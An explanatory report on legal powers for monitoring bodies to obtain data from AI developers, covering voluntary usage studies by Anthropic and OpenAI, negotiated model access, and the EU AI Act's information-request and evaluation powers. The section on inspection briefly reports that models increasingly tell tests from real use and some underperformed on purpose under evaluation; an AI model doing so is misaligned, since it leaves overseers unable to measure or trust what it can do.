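# Legal powers for monitoring bodies to compel data from AI developers

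## What monitoring bodies need to know and how they can obtain it

Legal powers to compel data from AI developers let a public authority require the companies that build AI models to publish, report or hand over information. Regulators want these powers mainly to enforce other rules, but the powers also matter for monitoring the spread of AI. A monitoring body is a public or independent institution, with or without enforcement duties, that tracks how AI develops and how its spread affects work, safety, energy use, public debate and people's wellbeing over time.

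Monitoring bodies work under time pressure. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments: acting on thin evidence may entrench a measure that does not work, while waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Some of the missing evidence does not exist yet, but some is already in the records of a few companies.

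### What public statistics and outside tests miss

Rough counts of AI users are public. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more in February 2026, and in July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a United Nations body, put weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion. These counts do not show what people use the systems for, or with what results. The UN panel also cites a report that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health or wellness. Such a figure can come only from the conversations themselves, which developers hold, or from what users remember of them.

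Testing a model from outside is of limited use because test scores are a poor guide to how the model behaves with the public. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that researchers had tuned to sound warm. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on benchmarks (standard tests) as more reliable models. Another study, in a medical setting, found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong benchmark results, but it required access to more than 300,000 real interactions.

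Incidents are hard to count. The UN panel links chatbots that flatter and agree with their users to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths. Outsiders learn of such cases when they reach a newspaper or a court, and nobody outside the company knows how many never do. Even with a full list, calculating a rate would require data on how much people use the chatbots. If known cases doubled from 10 to 20 while use tripled, the risk per conversation would have fallen by a third. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues find that individual harms from fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity are scarce.

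AI use inside a developer's own company is the hardest kind to observe from outside. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. Customers cannot test these systems and household surveys will not detect their use, yet the share of a company's research done by AI affects how soon the next models arrive. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, singles out the automation of AI research as something governments should track. It warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

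### Five routes from the developer to the monitoring body

A monitoring body can learn what a developer knows in five ways. The entries on false information describe the usual legal position, but individual statutes differ.

| Route | How it works | Who chooses the content | Who sees it | If the information is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary sharing | A developer publishes information or hands it over without a legal duty to do so | The developer, alone or in negotiation with the recipient | Everyone, or only the recipient | No reporting law applies; general law against deceiving consumers or investors may |
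| Publication duty | The law obliges a developer to put specified information before the public | The legislator sets the headings; the developer writes what goes under them | Everyone | An authority can seek a penalty where the law covers false statements; any reader can dispute the claim |
| Standing report | A developer sends information to an authority on a schedule or after a defined event | The legislator or the authority, in advance and for all developers alike | The authority, and others as far as the law allows | A penalty under the reporting law, if the authority finds out |
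| Information request | An authority makes a binding demand for information it specifies, backed by a penalty | The authority, case by case | The authority, and others as far as the law allows | Usually a fine for a wrong or misleading answer as well as for silence |
| Direct inspection | Officials, or experts they appoint, examine a model or premises themselves, by agreement or under a legal power | The inspectors, within the access they have | The inspectors and their authority | The developer has less room to misstate but can still conceal; the law may punish obstruction |

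Control over what is disclosed matters most when a monitoring body is tracking changes over time. A developer that shares data voluntarily, as some do when they publish studies of how people use their models, can reveal information that no official would have thought to request. But it can also change its categories or stop publishing, which breaks the series. Bengio and colleagues list legitimate reasons for withholding information, including intellectual property, competitive advantage and model security, but add that withholding details of training data can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material.

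A standing report is better than the other routes for tracking trends, since every developer answers the same question at the same intervals. Its questions may be out of date, though, because major legislation typically takes years while the best systems improve from month to month. An authority can send an information request within weeks of a new question arising, and the EU AI Act gives a power of this sort to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models. But each answer covers only one company at one time, and an authority must already know a good deal to ask the right questions.

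Penalties for false information deter only lies that someone can detect, and a confidential usage figure is hard to check when only the developer has the logs. Employees who can speak up safely make detection easier, which is presumably part of why *The Closing Window* pairs mandatory reporting with protection for whistleblowers. Penalties also don't stop a developer from giving a figure that is true but flattering, such as the growth in educational use without the growth in other uses. A monitoring body can prevent that only if it decides which figures the developer must report.

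Inspection comes closest to an independent check, though what it can establish depends on what the inspectors examine. They can learn what a model can do with access to the model itself, but they need logs and internal records to learn what people have done with it. Capability tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have performed below their ability when under evaluation. Most countries, including many advanced economies, also lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

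### Purpose limits and confidentiality

An authority may hold the data a monitoring body needs but be unable to share it because of a purpose limit or a confidentiality rule. A purpose limit allows the authority to use a legal power, or reuse the information obtained with it, only for a stated aim such as checking compliance. A confidentiality rule governs who may see the information afterwards and in what form.

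Suppose the law requires a company's chatbot to handle conversations about self-harm in a certain way, and a regulator suspects that it doesn't. The regulator demands the number of such conversations over six months. A monitoring body would want that number every month from every developer, along with the total number of conversations. The purpose limit may prevent the regulator from asking companies it has no reason to examine, or from requesting totals irrelevant to the suspected breach. It may also prevent the regulator from passing the number it obtains to a statistical office or a research institute. Even if the regulator can share the number, a confidentiality rule may prevent its publication.

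Existing laws limit the reuse of both enforcement data and statistical data. Under the EU's 2003 regulation on the enforcement of competition law, the European Commission may use information from an investigation only for the purpose for which it was collected, with some exceptions. In the United States, the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act covers data that an agency gathers for statistics under a pledge of confidentiality. The agency may not disclose these data in identifiable form for any other use without the respondent's consent. A monitoring body may therefore have to choose between collecting candid statistics and enforcing rules. Keeping the two separate can give a company less reason to distort its answers, because nobody can use them against it, but the public may then have to pay for the same facts twice or go without them.

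Statistical offices usually protect confidentiality by publishing only totals. This works badly when there are few firms, and the UN panel counts only a handful of actors that have trained frontier models, the most capable of their time. If two developers account for nearly all of a published total, each can subtract its own number to work out its rival's. A monitoring body would instead have to publish ranges or rates, or delay publication, and each option would lose some of the detail that made the data useful.

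### The early case for public measurement

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Jack Clark of the AI developer Anthropic made an early case for making AI measurement a public function. They observed that governments use inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but relied on convening experts to understand AI, which was slow and haphazard. They proposed a standing capacity to measure AI systems and their effects. Outside researchers could do part of the work, while government would set the objectives and keep the core datasets. They distinguished measurement, which reduces uncertainty about something, from monitoring, which repeats the measurement to detect changes.

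Whittlestone and Clark modelled their proposal on the testing of products already on sale. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found that accuracy differed markedly between demographic groups. Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results continuously, rather than from occasional audits. They also proposed tracking research through published papers, benchmark scores and estimates of the computing power behind each advance. Several of their suggested pilot projects concern society more than technology. These would track the use of AI for particular economic tasks to foresee changes in jobs, measure adoption in each sector, and record cases of harm nationally, much as the Partnership on AI's incident database had begun to do in 2020.

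The plan made almost no use of compulsion. According to a footnote, governments would study what is commercially available and would not seek "privileged access to corporate information" beyond what an ordinary customer could expect. The footnote made an exception for security, where some monitoring was expected to draw on classified data or confidential exchanges with industry. The restriction limits monitoring most on the question to which the footnote is attached, how AI capabilities are being deployed across different domains of society, because a customer can test a facial recognition product for bias but cannot see what other customers do with it.

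The plan also assumed that the sector would keep producing enough open data, although Whittlestone and Clark themselves predicted that, if governments did nothing, the information gap between governments and companies would widen and private interests would fund measurement schemes to suit themselves. Five years later, Bengio and colleagues report that much of what developers know about their training data, safety problems and internal evaluations remains undisclosed. *The Closing Window* accordingly calls for far more than customer access, with mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stocks as the minimum. But its narrower purpose is to help governments know when to restrain AI development, and a reporting scheme built for that would provide little information about jobs or wellbeing.

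### Scientific panels

Scientific panels are monitoring bodies that have no enforcement role and mainly assess other people's research. The *International AI Safety Report* came out of the summit governments held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024) records that the UK commissioned the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it and that an international panel advises him. The 2026 edition, to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes itself as a synthesis of existing research. Neither document mentions a power to demand data, and a government's commission to an academic could not by itself oblige a company to answer him. Companies take part voluntarily, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 edition.

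The UN panel has a more formal basis but no more power. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), provides for 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They are to synthesise and analyse existing research in one annual report that informs policy without prescribing it, and their remit excludes military AI. They may consult outside experts informally. The resolution encourages the private sector to contribute voluntarily to the panel's work, but it does not require states or companies to supply data.

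The seven domains in the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI include economic effects, the environment, democracy and child safety, and developers hold the best evidence on several of them. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) objects that the panel warns against developers assessing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them for its claims about capabilities. According to *The United Nations' First Scientific Report On AI* (Phillips, 2026), the panel acknowledges that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill so long as there is no rigorous independent assessment of the kind that medicines and aircraft undergo.

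Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its methods, its internal disagreements and its members' interests. Readers could then see how much each finding depends on a company's own figures. Replacing those figures is harder, because the panel can use only what developers choose to release or what another body with legal powers has obtained and is free to share.

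## What developers share by choice: usage studies and negotiated access

Developers share information voluntarily in two main ways. Some publish studies of how people use their products, and some also let a government body test a model on negotiated terms. Anthropic's Economic Index, which covers its Claude models, and OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT are among the most detailed public sources on what people do with chatbots. In spring 2026, both companies also took part in talks about access to their models, with very different results for the British and European authorities.

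### Anthropic's Economic Index

The Economic Index tracks what people ask Claude to do, and uses Claude to match those requests to the tasks of different occupations. *Economic primitives*, the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), explains that the company asks Claude about each anonymised transcript, including how complex the task was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the purpose was work-related, educational or personal.

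Until this year, each edition drew on about a week of use. The March edition, Anthropic's *Learning curves* (2026), covered 5 to 12 February. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the sample was one million conversations from the Claude app and Anthropic's own API, the interface through which other software uses the model. The ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on the app, down from 24% three months earlier, so people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks.

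For the latest edition, in June 2026, Anthropic (2026) switched to sampling conversations every day. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May, so a sample from that week alone would have badly overstated how often people ask Claude about tax. The daily data also showed that personal use rises from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. These figures cover the chat product and Cowork, a tool for longer tasks.

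The June edition also sorts conversations by their main output. Explanations were the most common at 17%, followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Another classifier rates how much Claude decides for itself, from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, than in chat and Cowork, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat and Cowork, but only one human prompt in Claude Code. Tracking that number over several years would be useful to anyone forecasting changes in office work.

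Usage logs don't show what happens to a user's job, so Anthropic launched a survey in April 2026 and linked about 9,700 responses to a sample of each respondent's sessions. One in ten thought they would likely lose their job within a year, and more than a third put a junior colleague's chance of losing theirs above 60%. The people who delegated most to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Anthropic concedes that enthusiasts may delegate more, and that people can lose skills while reporting that they learn.

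The survey sample also differs greatly from the general workforce. Roughly 30% of respondents worked in computer and mathematical occupations, which make up 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. Anthropic dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions between mid-May and early June, so a worker who had lost a job to AI and had little further use for Claude would not appear.

### OpenAI's study and the Signals series

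*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by a team from OpenAI, Duke University and Harvard, analysed the largest chatbot's consumer traffic. The team took one message from each of about 1.1 million randomly selected conversations dating from May 2024 to June 2025.

The researchers saw only category labels, not the messages themselves. An internal OpenAI tool first removed personal details. A small language model then sorted each message into categories that the researchers had defined in a written prompt. The model was also given up to ten earlier messages as context, since a message such as "10 more" means nothing on its own. To compare occupations, the researchers used employment data on about 130,000 users, which an outside vendor supplied in a "clean room", a system that runs only calculations approved in advance. The vendor released no figure for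 a group of fewer than 100 people.

The study's best-known result is that the work-related share of messages fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages more than tripled in that time, from 213 million to 716 million a day, but other messages grew eightfold, bringing total consumer traffic from 451 million to 2.6 billion messages a day. Readers can work this out only because the company published the total as well as the percentages. The percentages alone could suggest that ChatGPT was losing ground in the workplace.

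Nearly 80% of use fell under practical guidance, information-seeking or writing, and about 10% of all messages were requests for tutoring or teaching. Only 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection. Chatterji and colleagues contrast this with an earlier estimate, compiled by hand from online sources such as Reddit, in which therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI. The company's logs probably corrected a mistaken impression, because people who post about their chatbot are unlikely to be typical users. The small share does not make the subject unimportant, since 1.9% of 2.6 billion daily messages would be about 50 million.

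In February 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the study into a series called Signals and promised quarterly updates. According to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), the first release used 100,000 conversations and showed that the share of work-related use was still declining through December 2025. In May, OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) gave data for the first quarter, and a later OpenAI update ranked countries by their second-quarter use.

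### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has been fairly open about how it classifies messages. Chatterji and colleagues published most of their classification prompts and compared the model's labels with human judgements on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. They also released labels for 100,000 WildChat messages. Anyone can therefore test whether the categories make sense and whether another model would apply them the same way. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* (2026) also lets outsiders reuse the Signals figures for any purpose if they credit the source.

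But outsiders cannot draw their own sample of ChatGPT conversations, reclassify the existing sample using their own definitions, or confirm the message totals. WildChat is an imperfect substitute, because people who agree to publish their conversations may write about different things from people who expect privacy. Signals also omits figures for small groups and adds a calculated amount of random noise to its statistics to keep individuals from being identified. These measures protect users well, but they limit what researchers can learn about small places or unusual uses.

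The Economic Index has a similar weakness where the model assesses its own work. If Claude misunderstands a request, it may also misjudge whether it met it, and outsiders cannot correct the score because they have no transcripts. Human checks on the underlying method have been small. Chatterji and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers manually validated it on 100 conversations flagged for review and 100 picked at random.

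Researchers can also ask users for their records instead of asking the company. A second study with the same main title as OpenAI's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The researchers recruited them through Clickworker, an online platform for paid tasks, and a script in each participant's browser removed names and contact details before the upload. The histories cover several years and include each person's age, gender and country, so they are more detailed than OpenAI's sample of single messages. This detail also makes people easier to identify, so the researchers will share only part of the data, only with academics and under an agreement. Researchers can use donated histories to check a company's percentages for a particular group, but not to establish total use. People who do paid tasks online are also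 not a random sample of ChatGPT users.

### Gaps in coverage and timing

The two companies define their categories differently, so their percentages do not fit together.

| What the series measures | Claude (Economic Index) | ChatGPT (OpenAI's study and Signals) |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversations | Messages |
| Purpose | Work, personal or coursework | Work or not work |
| Handing over a task | "Automation": the user gives an instruction, or asks for corrections, with little other input | "Doing": the user asks for an output or a completed task |
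| Use by country | Share of all Claude use divided by share of the world's working-age population | Rank by messages per person |

Coding illustrates the problem. Chatterji and colleagues report that 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages concerned programming, compared with 33% of work-related Claude conversations in an earlier Anthropic paper. Counting only work-related ChatGPT messages narrows the gap, because technical help, which includes programming, calculation and data analysis, made up just over 10% of those messages in July 2025. The remaining gap may well reflect a real difference between the two groups of users, but nobody outside the companies can apply one definition to both sets of data.

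The country measures are also hard to use because they show only relative use. El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude* lists scores from the June data of 6.40 for Australia, 1.89 for Uruguay and 0.96 for Brazil, where 1 means use in proportion to the working-age population. These scores would not change if Claude use doubled in every country, nor would OpenAI's rankings if messages doubled everywhere.

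Business use is the largest known gap in OpenAI's figures. Its series covers only consumer plans, leaving out business and education products and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI says this understates workplace and educational use. If business products had carried one message for every four on consumer plans in June 2025, and all the business messages had concerned work, the overall work share would have been 42%, not 27%. Technical help fell from 12% of consumer messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding tools. An official who had only the consumer series could mistake such a move for a decline in AI-assisted programming. Anthropic's figures include API traffic, but only what customers send to it directly.

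OpenAI also excludes users who say they are under 18, people who have opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. Each exclusion has sound privacy reasons, but together they make the series almost useless for studying child safety, a subject the UN's scientific panel has to cover. Neither series measures AI use inside the developer's own research teams, although Anthropic publishes a separate index of AI-led research.

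Companies also decide when to publish. The third edition of the Economic Index, from Anthropic (2025), came out on 15 September 2025. The next three appeared after gaps of about four months, ten weeks and three months. In mid-November 2026, Anthropic still dated the data on its public dashboard to 26 June. OpenAI has promised to publish quarterly, but no law obliges it to keep that promise or to release unfavourable results. Anthropic improved the index by replacing weekly samples with daily ones, but the change made comparison with earlier editions harder. A statistical office would normally run the old and new methods side by side for a while.

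### Who decides what to publish

A company can publish accurate data and still leave out a whole subject. OpenAI's study sorted messages into 24 categories, including health and self-care, relationships, and cooking, but none records whether ChatGPT gave a harmful answer or whether the user seemed to be in danger. This was a reasonable choice for economists studying the value of a product, but it means the published data can't be used to calculate how often things go wrong.

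A dispute over such choices became public in late 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) relayed a *WIRED* report on departures from OpenAI's economic research team. Tom Cunningham, the second-named author of the usage study, had left in September, the month the study appeared, and at least one other member of the team had also left. According to *WIRED*'s sources, Cunningham's farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Other people, speaking anonymously, suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

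OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Aaron Chatterji as its first chief economist, and that the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had told staff in an internal message that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he added that because OpenAI put AI into the world as well as doing research, it had to "take agency for the outcomes".

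The evidence for suppression is limited. Much of the account depends on unnamed people, and eWeek identifies no specific finding that OpenAI withheld. OpenAI's reply doesn't settle the matter, since a team can grow while its managers become more selective about what it publishes. Kwon's message does confirm that the company considered its commercial role relevant to how it handled research. An independent institute would avoid that problem but would lack the company's logs.

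The bias may also be towards alarm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work, and David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using fear to win favourable regulation. A figure that looks neutral can also serve a commercial interest. Axios pointed out that the shift towards personal use could help OpenAI's new advertising business. A figure isn't necessarily wrong because its publisher benefits from it, but a reader who can't see the unpublished results has no good way to adjust for possible bias.

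### How selective publication distorts an average

Suppose four equally large developers each know what share of their systems' use replaces human work, and the figures are 20%, 30%, 50% and 60%. If only the first two publish, the average of the published figures is 25%, while the average across all four developers is 40%.

Both published figures are correct, so checking them more carefully would not remove the error. The error depends on how much of the market is missing and how far its average differs from the published one. The missing half averages 55%, which is 30 points above the published half, so the published average is 15 points too low. Someone who knew nothing about the other two developers could say only that the true average was between 12.5% and 62.5%, because each missing figure might be anything from 0 to 100%.

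Selection can also create a false trend. If the developer at 50% starts publishing a year later and nothing else changes, the public average rises from 25% to 33%, which newspapers might well report as a sharp increase in automation.

The actual problem is worse, because neither company publishes the share of use that replaces human work. Anthropic's automation measure records how a person hands a task to Claude, but not whether someone else would otherwise have been paid to do it.

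The size of the distortion depends on whether open developers differ from secretive ones, and some evidence suggests they do. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual assessment led from Stanford University, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose about their main models. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Stanford HAI (2025), the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes a top group scoring around 75, a middle group around 35 and a third group lower still. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, companies that sell mainly to other businesses are, on average, considerably more open than companies with consumer products. A public average based on the most open developers would therefore give too much weight to business customers and too little to the chatbots that people use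 at home.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Some of that fall may come from changes to the index, which added indicators on usage data and monitoring and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The scores measure how much companies disclose, not whether the information is accurate. Participation is voluntary. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports and six whose reports the index's staff compiled. Anthropic was among the six, although it has published detailed work on how people use Claude.

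### Negotiated access to models in spring 2026

Negotiated access can cover things that a developer would never publish, such as a model too dangerous for general release. One example was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. Its capabilities had set off a wide debate about cybersecurity.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Mythos directly. The institute had no statutory power to demand access and relied on Anthropic's agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that no other public authority had been able to test the model, and that European authorities had very little insight into it.

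The European Commission had by then held four or five meetings with Anthropic. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, spoke of "good exchanges" but would not speculate about access, and he avoided a journalist's question about whether the Commission had asked for it. iTnews reported that the two sides had not yet discussed access. OpenAI approached the Commission on its own initiative and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission welcomed the offer but had not decided which of its departments and agencies would use it.

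By early June, Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

The British tests are good evidence that a voluntary arrangement can work, since a public body examined one of the most sensitive models of the time without waiting for legislation. Cooperation may also make a test more useful, because a company that has agreed to it has less reason to provide only the bare minimum. A legal power would not have solved every problem the Commission faced. Wider access to a model with strong hacking abilities increases the risk that someone steals or misuses it. When a journalist asked what safeguards the Commission was preparing, Regnier gave no specifics.

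The Commission's experience counts against relying on such arrangements. Anthropic could decide which government saw Mythos and when, and the EU had no immediate remedy, although it is a far larger market than the UK. Lack of staff does not fully explain the difference, since Pisonero Hernández reports that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit. OpenAI's offer was useful but no substitute, because testing GPT-5.5 Cyber could not show what Mythos could do. A body that depends on goodwill may also hesitate to complain in public. That could be why Regnier avoided the question about a formal request, though a wish not to disturb the talks would explain it equally well.

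OpenAI's offer is weaker evidence for voluntary sharing than it looks, because the Commission was about to gain legal powers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory in August 2026. Both companies were therefore negotiating with a regulator that would soon be able to compel them. OpenAI also had other business with the Commission, which had said a month earlier that ChatGPT should count as a large online search engine under EU law. The British case is a better test of cooperation without compulsion, but it is a single case, and the institute could not require Anthropic to cooperate again on its next model.

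## The EU AI Office's information requests to model providers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and form part of many products. The AI Office exercises this power for the Commission, and the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirmed that the Office could now enforce the AI Act against these providers. According to Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, the providers' duties have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office had to rely on persuasion, as it did in the talks over Mythos.

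Some duties apply only to models "with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

### How a request works

The European Commission's *Article 91*, an online edition of the law as amended to July 2026, sets out the procedure for requesting information. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but it doesn't have to, so a provider can't delay a request by insisting on talks.

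The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The Act lets the Commission decide the length of the deadline. If a provider asks for more time, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the detailed rules of procedure, requires the Commission to consider whether a delay would harm its investigation.

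The Commission can demand the documentation that the Act already obliges a provider to keep, and also "any additional information" necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This lets officials ask new questions, for example about a risk nobody had in mind when the law passed. The provider must answer through its legal representatives. It may have its lawyers supply the information, but it remains fully responsible for any errors.

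The AI Act's scientific panel can also prompt a request. The European Commission has appointed 60 independent experts to the panel, most of them academics, to advise the AI Office and warn it of systemic risks. If the panel makes a well-founded case, the Commission may demand information that the panel needs for its tasks, provided that access is necessary and proportionate. The Commission may also refuse, and the panel cannot send requests to companies itself. The UN's scientific panel has no comparable way to obtain information.

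### Escalation to evaluation and fines

If the answers are insufficient to judge compliance, the AI Office can examine the model itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the scientific panel, without first sending an information request.

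Under the implementing regulation, the Commission may ask for the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It may demand every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, presumably so that the company can't work out what they are testing. Outside experts may carry out the evaluation, but the Commission must check their commercial ties to providers over at least the previous 12 months.

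These rules concern access to a model and the systems around it. They do not mention records of what customers have done with the model, so a monitoring body that wants to know how it is used would still depend on information requests. The Commission also cannot count on quick access when a company's home country restricts it, since a European fine gives the company little reason to break that country's law. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported in October that the EU had needed months to test Mythos after US export control orders, and that an EU official admitted the problem could recur.

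The penalties for refusing an information request are the same as those for refusing access to a model. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the European Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request, or supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine would be €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, and €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million.

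Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, gives a lower ceiling on fines, 1% or €7.5 million, for failures to answer or provide access. This is a mistake, since Article 101 lists both failures under the 3% ceiling. The figures probably come from Article 99(5), which sets that lower ceiling for providers of AI systems that give false information to national authorities or certification bodies, according to a law firm's account on Mondaq, a legal publishing site.

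Imposing a fine would take time, because the Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each new request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a maximum of ten years. A penalty that comes years later may still help enforce the rules, but it is of little use to a monitoring body that needs last quarter's figures.

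If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market.

### What providers must already record

Much of the information the AI Office can demand should already exist. The following duties come from Articles 53 and 55 of the Act and from Annex XI, which lists the contents of the technical documentation.

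| Information | Models covered | What the provider does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's intended tasks, design, size, training process and data, computing power used, and known or estimated energy consumption | General-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Keeps it up to date and hands it to the AI Office on request |
| The model's abilities and limits | General-purpose models, except some open-source ones | Gives it to companies that build the model into their products |
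| A summary of the training content | All general-purpose models | Publishes it |
| Evaluation methods and results, including tests in which people try to make the model misbehave | Models with systemic risk | Keeps them with the technical documentation |
| Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Models with systemic risk | Reports them to the AI Office without undue delay |

Only incident reports reach the AI Office without a request. Providers keep figures for their models' energy consumption on file until officials ask for them. Officials could collect these figures from every provider and track them over time, which would help researchers study AI's environmental effects. However, Annex XI of the AI Act doesn't specify whether the figures should cover only training or also the energy used to answer customers, so two providers could answer honestly and give figures that shouldn't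 be added together.

The Act defines a serious incident by its result: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers may therefore have no duty to report near misses, which are often the earliest sign of a growing problem. Incident reports also omit the total amount of activity, so the AI Office cannot calculate an incident rate from them alone.

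The required documents do not record how many people use a model for work, how many ask it for medical advice, or how much of the provider's own research it does.

### How far monitoring questions can go

Under Article 91(1), any additional information the AI Office requests must be necessary to assess compliance, so the Office has to connect each question with a duty in the Act. It could probably ask how many attempts at computer crime a provider detected last quarter, and among how many accounts, because providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks. The Commission's list of these risks, quoted in AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), includes "cyber offense" and "harmful manipulation". The Office would find it much harder to justify asking what share of conversations concerns office work, because no rule requires that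 share to be high or low.

The AI Office also supervises some finished products, such as a chatbot made by the company that built its underlying model. According to the Mondaq account, the Office can inspect these providers' premises and interview people there. These powers cover products that the public uses directly, but officials must still use them to check compliance.

Article 91(3) replaces the compliance test with one based on the needs of the scientific panel. The paragraph appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to the panel's tasks "under Article 68(2)", but Article 68(2) sets out the qualifications that panel members must have, and both Article 92 and the implementing regulation cite it for that purpose. The tasks are in Article 68(3). A court would very probably read the reference as a slip, since the provision would otherwise be useless, but a provider could use the error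 as a reason to refuse a request.

On that reading, the panel may need information to warn of systemic risks, advise on which models belong in the highest category, develop evaluation methods, and support the authorities that police the market. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if they stem from the abilities of the most advanced models and can spread widely. The panel could therefore ask for evidence about a danger before anyone suspected a company of breaking a rule. If its members thought that long conversations with chatbots were making some users ill, they could ask every major provider for the number of such conversations and the total number of conversations.

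Providers may even have to disclose user numbers. Annex XIII of the Act lists the number of registered business users and end users among the criteria for classifying a model as one with systemic risk, and the scientific panel's tasks include advising on this classification. Article 101 penalises failure to comply with any request under Article 91, so a provider could be fined as much for withholding these numbers as for refusing a compliance request.

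This route is wider than Article 91(1), but it does not give the panel a general power to collect statistics. Productivity gains are not a risk, and gradual changes in employment would be difficult to attribute to the special abilities of the most advanced models. The panel must also show that each request is proportionate, which would be easier for a single total than for detailed monthly returns. The panel's role in the requests so far is unclear. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reported that the AI Office had acted on the panel's advice, but Article 91(3) requires a substantiated request, not just advice.

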